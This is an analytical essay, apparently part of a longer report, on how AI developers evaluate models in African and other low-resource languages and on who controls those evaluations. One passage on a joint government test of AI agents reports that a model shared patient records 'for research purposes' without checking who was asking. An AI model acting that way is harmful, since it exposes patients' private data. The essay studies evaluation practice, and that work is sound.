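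Uppadhyay and colleagues credit three releases (Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS) with some contamination testing, but Llama 3 could be the only one that did any. For Gemma, they cite "quality reweighting", which sounds like a way of preparing training data. For GPT-OSS, they cite TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI describes as a test of whether models can fix mistakes in laboratory protocols.

### Working directly with a developer

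The GPT-4o system card is the clearest case of researchers from a grassroots collective getting tests in African languages into a frontier release. OpenAI worked with outside researchers and "language facilitators" on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. They translated ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about things people often get wrong. Fluent speakers also helped create a new reading test, Uhura Eval, in three of the languages.

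The partners described the work in a paper on the Uhura benchmark later in 2024. Its authors include OpenAI staff, as well as Israel Abebe Azime, Jesujoba Alabi and David Adelani, who list Masakhane as an affiliation elsewhere. OpenAI also put all three datasets on Hugging Face, so other developers could use them.

These are the scores of GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o, as percentages:

| Language | ARC-Easy | TruthfulQA | Uhura Eval |
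|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7 → 94.8 | 81.3 → 81.4 | No test |
| Amharic | 27.4 → 71.4 | 42.6 → 55.4 | 41.6 → 44.2 |
| Hausa | 28.8 → 75.4 | 37.6 → 59.2 | 41.9 → 59.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 30.0 → 70.0 | 42.9 → 59.1 | No test |
| Swahili | 83.5 → 86.5 | 62.0 → 64.4 | No test |
| Yoruba | 31.7 → 65.8 | 41.3 → 51.1 | 41.9 → 60.5 |

The science scores rose by 34 to 47 points in every African language except Swahili, where GPT-4 was already strong. The reading results are less certain because the test is small. GPT-4 answered 32 of the 77 Amharic questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 34, a difference that could easily be luck. The Hausa and Yoruba parts are larger, and the gains there are too big to dismiss.

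OpenAI's summary of these results gives the wrong scores for the Hausa science questions. It lists 6.1% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 71.4% for GPT-4o, but according to its own table those are the Amharic scores. The Hausa scores were 26.1% and 75.4%.

The second mistake matters more. OpenAI writes that GPT-4o narrowed the gap with English on both translated tests in all five languages, compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 25.3 to 30.3 points in Yoruba and from 13.6 to 17.0 in Swahili, because the English score rose more. Compared with GPT-4, the claim is true except on the Swahili science questions. Anyone could have caught this mistake from the table, which is a good argument for publishing results by language.

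Even in this project, little of the material was original. Counting each language version separately, the tests had about 7,100 questions in African languages, and only 490 (7%) came from the new reading test. The rest kept the topics of the English versions. TruthfulQA, for example, tests common misconceptions, but a Hausa speaker in Kano may have grown up with different ones.

The next major system card also showed little sign of the collaboration. For GPT-5, OpenAI had professional translators put MMLU into 13 languages and reported only that the new models did about as well as existing ones. The multilingual section doesn't mention Uhura. OpenAI's public version of the translated MMLU includes Swahili and Yoruba but not Amharic, Hausa or Northern Sotho. If the 13 languages come from that set, OpenAI dropped at least three of the five African languages within a year.

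The collective's members got OpenAI to test its models in five languages once. There is no public evidence that the results changed how OpenAI trained its models. They may have, since companies rarely explain such decisions publicly, but a collective can't count on it.

### Tests that developers make themselves

OpenAI's public translation of the exam, MMMLU (Multilingual Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers 14 languages. Anthropic also used it for its older table of results by language, so the two companies' scores were roughly comparable, an advantage that few grassroots tests have.

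MMMLU is better than nothing for a Yoruba speaker. Its professional translators probably made fewer mistakes than a machine would have at the time. But American students collected the original questions, and Yoruba speakers had no say in the subjects.

OpenAI took a different approach with IndQA, which it announced in November 2025. The test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages about Indian culture and everyday life, written by 261 experts from India. The questions are original rather than translated, as many collectives have long recommended. But OpenAI recruited the experts, set the format and decided which questions to keep. It kept questions that its strongest models had trouble with, so a low score on IndQA doesn't show that models know less about India than about other places.

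Critics of translated tests may have influenced OpenAI's decision to create IndQA, but the company also gave a commercial reason, which was that India was ChatGPT's second-largest market. A language community without many paying customers can't expect the same treatment.

### Volunteers that a company brings together

Global MMLU and INCLUDE both drew on volunteers around Cohere For AI, the company lab that had organised Aya. For Global MMLU, professional translators and volunteers corrected machine translations of the MMLU questions. Annotators also marked which questions require knowledge of a particular culture, so developers could score those separately. For INCLUDE, contributors collected questions from exams in their own countries.

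This is the most successful of the five routes so far, at least by the number of developers who use the tests. INCLUDE is one of the three tests that Uppadhyay and colleagues found most often, and Anthropic has reported results on both. Cohere has also used the volunteers' work in its models. Uppadhyay and colleagues name the Aya family as the best example of open reporting, with tests in 23 to 70 languages, depending on the model.

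The format probably explains much of this. Both tests use multiple-choice questions, as MMLU does, so a developer can score them with a script and get one percentage per language. AfroBench's overall average is harder to explain to a customer. Each of the two tests also covers more than 40 languages on several continents, so a developer can address many markets by adding one test to a system card.

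INCLUDE is especially encouraging for collectives because it shows that developers will accept local questions if the format is familiar. But that format, the multiple-choice exam, can't show whether a model writes natural Thai or understands a voice message in Luo.

Volunteers on this route have more influence than the translators OpenAI hired, because they can choose exams and correct questions. But they still work within a project that a company lab designed. If the lab closed or lost interest, the volunteers would have to find another host or build their own organisation.

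### Shared testing software

A collective can also make its test so easy to run that nobody needs to ask for help. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer research group, maintains a program called the Language Model Evaluation Harness. A test in the harness is mainly a short file that specifies where to download the questions, how to word the prompt and how to score the answer. Once the file exists, a researcher can run the test on a new model with a single command.

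BigScience's evaluation volunteers built their own extended version of this program for BLOOM. AfroBench provided harness tasks for its datasets, which made the benchmark easy to run, and Yu and colleagues used those tasks to keep their scores comparable with earlier ones.

Yu and colleagues wanted to improve open models in 20 African languages by training them further on about 26 billion tokens of text. They had to decide what kind of text to use, so they trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B on different mixtures and compared them on four African-language tests:

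| Training text | Translation | Maths | Exam questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary text | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Ordinary text, code, maths and machine translations | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

Training on ordinary text, most of it in African languages, made the model much better at translation but slightly worse at exam questions, and did not improve its maths. Adding code, maths and machine-translated documents fixed both problems. If the team had tested only translation, it would have had no reason to add them. The final scores may be slightly too high because the team chose the training mixture using the same tests, but the gains are large.

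The team also used AfroBench to choose a commercial model for translating training documents into 17 African languages. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because of its strong AfroBench results, so OpenAI gained some business through a benchmark that it had not included in its own reports. If enough customers chose models this way, developers would have a reason to publish the scores themselves.

These effects on how people build and buy models are real, and two of the team's six members work at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. But the resulting AfriqueLLM models have at most 14 billion parameters and aren't frontier releases. Large developers already have their own testing software, and although the harness removes a practical obstacle for them, it doesn't give them a reason to care about the result.

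### Pressure from governments

Governments can, at least in principle, give developers a reason to use the tests. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, developers made the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. Uppadhyay and colleagues quote one of these, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", as calling for AI systems to be effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases".

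Few collectives would disagree with that phrase, but it doesn't specify any language, test or passing score. A company could meet it with a thorough study of 50 languages or one more exam in Hindi. Other governments have begun to run multilingual tests together, which may make such promises more concrete.

One hint that the summit mattered is that Anthropic included MILU in both its July and September cards, although Uppadhyay and colleagues list it among the tests that developers almost never used. The timing is consistent with a response to the summit, but equally consistent with Anthropic wanting more Indian customers or an engineer coming across a good dataset. Without an explanation from Anthropic, this is weak evidence that the commitments had an effect.

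More specific rules might achieve more, because a rule that requires developers to report a particular result is much harder to satisfy with a general statement. Anthropic cites California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice in the Opus 5 card when it explains how it documents severe risks. The card's evaluations of chemical, biological and autonomy risks fill more than 20 pages, about ten times the space for languages. Anthropic tested for such risks before these rules existed, so the law only partly explains this coverage.

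Uppadhyay and colleagues propose a standard evaluation card on which every developer would list its datasets for each language and account for contamination. A regulator or a large public buyer could require the card without choosing the tests. If the row for Khmer were blank, a Cambodian ministry would at least know that it needs to do its own testing.

### Why developers prefer a few comparable tests

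Developers seldom explain why they leave a test out, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from how they work. The cost of running the model is probably a minor reason. In the Wolof budget above, running a model through the whole test costs $137.50, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

Comparison with competitors' models seems to matter much more. In the September card, Anthropic says it generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' own results or from public leaderboards. If no competitor reports AfroBench, Anthropic would have to test the other models itself or publish its own score without a comparison. Each company can therefore have a good reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would be happy to use the test.

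Each additional language also takes some staff time. To score the translated MMLU, OpenAI's program searched each response for translations of the word "Answer". Someone had to find those translations and check that the program recognised them. A mistake at this step can make a good model score very poorly, and nobody on the team may know enough Hausa to notice. A suite as varied as AfroBench creates more chances for such mistakes.

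Developers may also hold back because they doubt the tests' quality, given the errors in FLORES and IrokoBench. A developer could reasonably hesitate to publish a low score that errors in the test might have caused. It could also use those errors as an excuse, since the English tests it reports contain errors too. A collective can weaken the excuse by publishing its error checks, with version numbers and a named contact.

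Low scores also bring bad publicity. A company that reports 95% in French and 40% in Wolof invites headlines about the Wolof score, which it could usually avoid by not testing Wolof at all. Outside testing removes that advantage. If a collective publishes the 40% anyway, the company may prefer to present the figure itself, along with its plans to improve it.

The preference for a few tests can be good for speakers. If every developer chose its own Yoruba test, buyers couldn't compare the scores, and most of the 23 releases are already close to that situation. Collectives could take advantage of the preference by agreeing on one small test per language and promoting it together.

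Better models could also help the collectives. Developers drop tests on which nearly every model does well, as OpenAI did with two safety evaluations when it released GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 already does nearly as well on the exam questions in Yoruba as in English, so this kind of exam will soon reveal little about how well the best models handle Yoruba. Developers will then need harder tests, and a collective that already has 1,000 difficult questions about spoken Yoruba can offer one.

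### Adoption and influence

A developer can adopt a test or a language without a collective's influence. Yoruba, for example, appears in the GPT-4o card, MMMLU and Global MMLU, and members of Masakhane have worked on Yoruba tests since the group's first year. But Yoruba also has tens of millions of speakers, many of them in Nigeria, where a company could expect to find many customers. OpenAI might have added it without ever hearing of Masakhane.

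Northern Sotho's inclusion in the GPT-4o system card is modest evidence of influence, but stronger than Yoruba's because commercial demand explains it less well. Northern Sotho has far fewer speakers than Hausa or Yoruba, and most of them live in South Africa, where many potential customers also use English. Its inclusion is easier to explain by who the partners were and which speakers they could recruit.

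Collectives may also have had an indirect effect that is hard to document. Their members trained researchers, some of whom now work at or with large companies. Their papers got the field to accept low scores in African languages as a problem, and later teams could build on their datasets. A developer that runs Global MMLU in Yoruba may be benefiting from this work without knowing it. But multilingual models might have improved anyway as companies looked for customers outside rich countries, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much the collectives and the search for customers each contributed.

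A collective could gather better evidence of its influence by publishing a dated list of requests to developers, such as "report Amharic results by June", and recording what each company did. If the companies it asked added Amharic more often than those it didn't, the case that it influenced them would be stronger. It should also ask companies for their reasons. A short reply from an engineer saying "we used your dataset because the licence was clear" would be more informative than another mention in a table.

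### Safety tests in African languages

Safety tests check how a model responds to harmful requests. A tester might ask in Hausa for help running a phone scam and see whether the model refuses. The tester should also ask how to report a scam, because a model that refuses both requests can't help a victim. A model can pass such a test in English and fail it in Hausa if its safety training included little Hausa.

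Multilingual safety results are even rarer than other multilingual results. Uppadhyay and colleagues found them for four of the 23 releases, two from Cohere (Tiny Aya and Command A) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

Developers do somewhat more than these numbers reflect. For GPT-4o, OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages. For GPT-5, OpenAI says its main tests of harmful requests "cover multiple languages". It doesn't report safety results for each language in either case, so a Hausa speaker can't tell whether anyone tried a request in Hausa.

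Four researchers at Masakhane asked, in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, which African languages future safety benchmarks should cover first. They compared the 57 African languages in FLORES-200, plus Nigerian Pidgin, on four measures: the amount of web text, how well Google's Gemini translates into the language, the number of speakers, and whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. They did not run any safety tests themselves.

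| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, Northern Sotho |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi, Tunisian Arabic |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Ewe, Lingala, Moroccan Arabic |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

This is a sensible first list for somebody with a limited budget. The 15 "fully ready" languages include most of the continent's largest, and a team could find annotators for all of them. But the Masakhane researchers give no formula for combining the four measures, and some placements are odd. Moroccan Arabic is only "emerging", even though it has more text in FineWeb2, a large web collection, than any other African language. Perhaps Gemini translates into it badly, or perhaps it was rated lower because Morocco was still drafting its AI policy.

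A national policy seems the least useful of the measures. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had one. A policy may help a government respond to a dangerous model, but it doesn't affect whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Moroccan Arabic or whether anyone can write a test for that.

The dependence on FLORES is more serious. Apart from Nigerian Pidgin, any language missing from FLORES goes into the lowest category, so its priority depends on which languages the makers of a translation test chose to include. The translation scores also come from FLORES, and the researchers attribute the low scores in Yoruba to known problems in that dataset. Yoruba still ended up in the top category, but a smaller language with the same problem might not.

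Ranking languages this way also favors those that models already handle well, whereas safety problems may be most likely to go unnoticed in languages that models handle badly. The researchers prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used software to identify the language of each reply. It usually answered Swahili prompts in Swahili, but it often failed or switched to English when prompted in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo or Bambara. The software may have misidentified some replies, since such programs also work less well in small languages. A Bambara speaker who asks about a medicine and gets a confident answer in poor Bambara could come to harm, even though the model is too weak in the language to help a criminal much.

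Who paid for the report may matter more than its ranking. MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes widely used AI benchmarks, funded it through a grant with the Masakhane Research Foundation. If MLCommons uses the list to build a safety test, Masakhane's members will have helped choose the test's languages before any developer runs it. That would give them far more say than writing another dataset and hoping a company noticed it.

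Testing in the languages lower down need not wait until they are "ready". A few dozen requests in Wolof, with two speakers to read the replies, would be enough to show whether a model explains how to run a phone scam when asked in Wolof, though too few for a reliable score. A developer could then fix that problem before the next release.

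## Judging who controls an evaluation

Masakhane's members helped choose languages for a safety test that MLCommons may build. Whoever builds it would still have to write the prompts, decide which responses are dangerous and run the models. A collective could be listed as a partner whether it did all of that work or almost none of it. Adan and colleagues offer a way to tell the difference using published documents.

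### The questions to ask

Their framework is called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers both design authority and infrastructure authority, which makes five questions:

| Dimension | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Power: design | Who decides what to test and how to score it? | Authors' roles, origin of the tasks and scoring rules |
| Power: infrastructure | Who controls the computing, data, money and model access? | Acknowledgements, descriptions of where the models ran |
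| Access | On what terms does the team get these resources, and for how long? | Eligibility rules, expiry dates, renewal terms |
| Adequacy | Is the evaluation rigorous, and does it fit the place it is about? | Sample sizes, local tasks, checks on automatic judges |
| Independence | Can the team choose what to test, publish and repeat the work without anyone's approval? | Publication terms, later rounds of testing |

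Design authority can mean setting an evaluation's rules or only supplying material under rules someone else set. A volunteer who writes 50 scam messages in Wolof is supplying material. Setting the rules includes deciding whether a model fails if it writes half a scam message and then stops.

A team holds infrastructure authority if it controls its resources for the funded period and the provider can't withdraw them at will. Adan and colleagues therefore count foundation grants as the team's own resources and provider credits as partial control. They record authorship separately, because being named on a paper doesn't enable someone to rerun the test.

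Combining the two kinds of power gives four configurations:

| | The team has at least partial control of infrastructure | Others control infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| The team leads the design | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| Others lead the design | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The independence in the first of these is "constrained" because such a team can still run out of money or volunteers.

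### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, examined 47 closely and kept 12. Three researchers independently rated each project using public documents, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Project | Design | Infrastructure | Independence |
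|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | African-led | African-led | High |
| Lelapa AI (its InkubaLM language model) | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | African-led | External | Partial |
| A critique of a medical benchmark and a review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Analysis only |
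| Kenya's part in a government test of AI agents | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Kenya's part in a government multilingual test | External | External | None |
| Georgia Tech's test of medical models and a Barcelona ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed |

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a recognition system needs in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the study's roughly 20 hours on high-end graphics processors. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti collected over 115,000 tweets in five languages and had volunteers help label them. The universities had no dedicated funding and used their own computers and some paid cloud services. Neither team needed a company's approval to run its tests or publish.

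Neither project needed much computing power, which is encouraging. But both teams mainly tested models they had trained or adapted themselves. A team that wants to test a closed commercial model has to go through the company that owns it, so the two best-rated projects are a poor guide to whether a collective can independently evaluate a frontier developer's models.

The Barcelona study shows that computing power isn't always the obstacle. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients, and ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images. The analysis ran on a single consumer graphics card in Spain. The African hospitals could probably have obtained one, but they had no documented part in designing the study or analysing the results.

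Adan and colleagues connect these cases to what Png, a researcher on AI governance, called the "paradox of participation" in 2022. The paradox is that institutions formally include people from poorer countries but leave them out of decisions about money and priorities. Adding more of them as co-authors would not give them a say in those decisions.

### IrokoBench, step by step

Masakhane's members led IrokoBench, but the questions and stored answers came from English tests. Rating the design "African-led" is fair because nobody forced the members to use those tests, but the rating doesn't show that they adopted many of somebody else's rules about what to measure.

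The infrastructure came from Lacuna Fund and Cohere For AI grants, Oracle computing credits, and research programmes at OpenAI and Google. The team controlled the translations but not the commercial models.

None of the five sources renews access automatically. OpenAI doesn't disclose how long its research access lasts, and none of the commercial programmes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. The Lacuna Fund, by contrast, requires open data and public results.

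Adequacy is mixed. The translation is careful, but some Lingala items are faulty and many questions have little to do with life in Lomé or Kinshasa.

The team published GPT-4o's very low score in Ewe maths even though OpenAI had supported the project. This is evidence against assuming that researchers soften their findings to keep their access, though one result doesn't prove that they never do.

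Repeating the evaluation is also fairly cheap, at about $600 per model. This assumes one wording per question, which takes about 21,850 requests for a full run, and the prices assumed for the Wolof test. Masakhane could pay this instead of applying for credits, though the company could still close its account. For models that anyone can download, the team could keep a copy and run it on rented computers for years. A single rating of the team's independence would therefore miss that it is partial for closed models and potentially higher for open ones.

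### Problems with the ratings

Adan and colleagues appear to apply their own rule inconsistently. The rule counts a foundation grant as the team's own resource and provider credits as partial control. IrokoBench had both, yet they rated its infrastructure as external. They rated Lelapa AI, which relied on free Microsoft credits, as partial.

If IrokoBench, AfroBench and Uhura were also rated partial, they would move from dependent innovation to constrained independence. Dependent innovation would then contain only the two projects that ran no models. The difference may be justified, since Lelapa AI had venture funding and was testing its own model, while the Masakhane teams needed companies to let them use the models they tested. But the written rule doesn't include that distinction.

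Adan and colleagues' main finding is that teams with design authority alone never got beyond partial independence. They acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence, but they present this limit as something learned from the cases. The limit also seems to follow from their definitions, because they define partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. A team with no infrastructure authority could hardly score higher, whatever the 12 projects looked like.

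The cases describe which arrangements exist, who supplied what, and how little Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti needed. They can't show how common each arrangement is, because 12 well-documented projects are a small and probably unusual sample.

### Vavanagi in Papua New Guinea

The questions also apply outside Africa, for instance to Vavanagi, the Hula translation platform. It has collected translations but has not yet tested any models. The community could set some sentences aside as a translation test.

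Speakers started the project and run it, so they hold nearly all the design authority. But one administrator chooses the English sentences that go in, and therefore has a lot of influence over what a future test would cover.

The infrastructure is cheap, and the community controls most of it. Olewale and colleagues report total technology costs of under $20. Urban members, who tend to have more disposable income, pay into a prize pool, and translators, mostly in the village, earn 0.10 kina per sentence from it. At that rate, all 12,124 sentence pairs would cost about 1,212 kina, which 13 people could cover by each giving the top contribution of 100 kina. The records are stored in a commercial cloud database, but the administrator can export them.

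Access depends on the administrator, not on a grant or a provider's research programme, so a second person with the same permissions would make the project safer.

Adequacy would be the weak point, because the test has only four reviewers and half its sentences have eight words or fewer. A model could do well on it and still fail to translate a long story. The reviewers accepted 91% of sentences after one translation, which Olewale and colleagues take as a sign that translators and reviewers agree on quality, but it could also mean that the reviewers are lenient. A second, separate review of a sample would help settle this.

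The community could publish its results without asking anyone. It also largely controls both design and infrastructure, so Vavanagi would count as constrained independence, even though its test might be less rigorous than IrokoBench. A team can have a lot of authority over a mediocre evaluation, so it makes sense to judge adequacy separately.

### Three joint tests by governments

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced AI. Ten of them belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Kenya is its only African member. Adan and colleagues used the network's three published joint tests to check whether the split between design and infrastructure occurs only in poor countries.

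The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in November 2024 and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The report doesn't name the other members that contributed.

In February 2025 the network tested how two open models responded to harmful requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in every language, wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis. Kenya's staff reviewed the Swahili replies and wrote the section on Swahili. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests.

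Kenya did more in July 2025, when the network tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or file search. Kenya's ten fraud and phishing tasks made up about 6% of the 156 tasks in each language, based on figures in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring guide.

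Kenya's reviewers also found problems that a pass rate would not show. The stronger model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking, and the weaker one often switched to English.

Adan and colleagues counted the exercises in which each institute took each role:

| Institute | Any recorded role | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
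| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |

By this count, the institutes that led each test also ran the models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU AI Office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, but there is no record of the Office designing any new part.

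Canada is the most informative case because it could surely have afforded to run models but, like Kenya, has no recorded runs. It translated material, reviewed replies and wrote analyses of Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenya did for Swahili. National wealth therefore doesn't fully explain who runs the models, though Canada may have chosen its role while Kenya had little choice.

The counts depend on how each report describes the work. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a leader of the July 2025 test alongside Britain and Singapore, but Adan and colleagues list Japan as a contributor. If Australia's version is right, Japan led the test with no recorded model runs of its own, which is an exception to the rule that leaders run the models.

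Adan and colleagues stress that a role may also have gone unrecorded. Kenya's staff, for example, could have run models informally. Institutes also work together outside these exercises. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* was a joint project with South Korea.

Kenya may not need formal permission to repeat a test, either. Vij and colleagues put the February 2025 questions online with Moonshot, the free software that Singapore used, and the two models were open, so Kenya's institute could download everything. The institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no dedicated computing on the public record, so money for computers might help it more than a new agreement would.

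*Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research in September 2026. The same questions apply to that partnership. Kenya would have more authority if the institute could test Claude on its own tasks, publish the results without Anthropic's approval and do the same with the next model.

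### Whether volunteers represent speakers

Even if a collective controls the design, computing and publication of an evaluation, its members might be the wrong people to decide what a good answer is. In each of the last two joint tests, four credited staff from Kenya's institute assessed replies in a language also spoken in Tanzania, Uganda and several other countries, so a Tanzanian might reasonably ask who chose them.

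The same question applies to volunteers. Members of these groups are probably better educated and better connected than most speakers of their languages. Masakhane recruited partly through universities and Twitter, SEACrowd's instructions are in English, and many researchers on African languages work abroad.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), writing about participation in AI generally in *Power to the People?*, argue that an open invitation never reaches everyone and usually misses the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. The word "community" can also hide differences in power among its members. They discuss Masakhane as a case of real participation but give no figures on its members' education or where they live, so its share of well-connected members is inferred from how it recruits.

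Vavanagi shows how this could affect a test. Reviewers noticed that translators used words borrowed from Tok Pisin, a language spoken across Papua New Guinea, such as *ketolo* for kettle. Teenagers in the village often speak Tok Pisin to each other. If the reviewers replaced every borrowed word with an older one, a model that wrote the way the teenagers speak would lose points. Olewale and colleagues' five-level scale can't detect this because it treats the language community as a single group.

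Representation matters more for some questions than for others. Almost any fluent speaker can tell whether a Hausa sentence is missing a verb. Deciding whether a joke about a marriage is insulting takes men and women of different ages and regions. It is up to a clan whether a public test may include its song, even if the sample of speakers is balanced.

A collective can disclose these limits with little effort by publishing how many reviewers it had by region, age group, gender and schooling, without their names. If 18 of 20 Swahili reviewers were graduates in Nairobi, readers would know to be careful with its results on farming advice. The collective could then pay for a few sessions in villages, where a member reads the answers aloud and records people's ratings.

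Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies can use participation to gain legitimacy. They point out that British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and could present this as local participation. A developer could similarly treat the approval of a few educated volunteers as the approval of all Yoruba speakers. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so the warning came largely from inside the industry.

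### Central tests and the replies

If volunteers can't claim to represent all speakers, perhaps public institutions should set the tests. A ministry that wants to compare two models in Swahili and Khmer learns little from scores of 70% and 60% if one collective accepted partial answers and the other did not. Developers could also choose whichever test gives their models the best scores. A single test from a known institution is harder to dismiss, and a government body can pay staff to repeat it for every new model. Companies may be more willing to share an unreleased model with a few such bodies than with hundreds of volunteers. There is no documented case of any of the 12 African projects testing a commercial model before its release.

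The network's guidance supports much of this. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, so that differences in scores come from the answers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agreed methods should make evaluations by different institutes easier to compare. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for standardised practices.

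Birhane and colleagues think elected governments should settle matters of major public concern, rather than participation exercises run by private groups. Voters can replace a government that neglects their language, but not the organisers of a Slack group.

The weakest part of this case is the assumption that identical scoring is equally accurate everywhere. In the July 2025 test, one automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers on about 30% of fraud tasks in Swahili and 9% in Korean. Some of the gap may come from stricter reviewers in Kenya, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong more often in one language. NAAIMES itself recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which for a multilingual test should mean a sample in each language.

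Adan and colleagues point out that the judges in that test did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, whose speakers had little control over the scoring. India has no institute in the network. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors. The February 2025 test is a good reason for caution, because its judge disagreed with reviewers most often in Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leaders.

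Democratic accountability also doesn't extend to people in other countries. Singapore's institute answers to Singapore's government, which has no duty to Swahili speakers in Mombasa. NIST (2026) announced that its AI centre, the American counterpart, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement science. A government institute closer to the speakers could help. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini's new centre is meant to reduce reliance on outside assessments. But minority-language speakers may trust their own government less than a foreign one.

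Central test makers also make mistakes that volunteers later find, such as the Hausa errors in FLORES. Common rules are still useful for anything that several languages share, such as how to report the number of questions or the margin of error, but the argument for having the same few institutes write all the rules is much weaker.

Adan and colleagues propose that each member of a joint test should lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring. They also want each member to have direct access to the models for several years and the right to publish separately and reuse the data. Kenya could, for example, design the fraud tasks and scoring for every language, while France and South Korea translated and reviewed them. The results would be as comparable as they are now because everyone would use the same tasks. A collective such as Masakhane could supply reviewers for languages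 that Kenya's staff don't speak, as long as the agreement let it publish its disagreements with the official scores.
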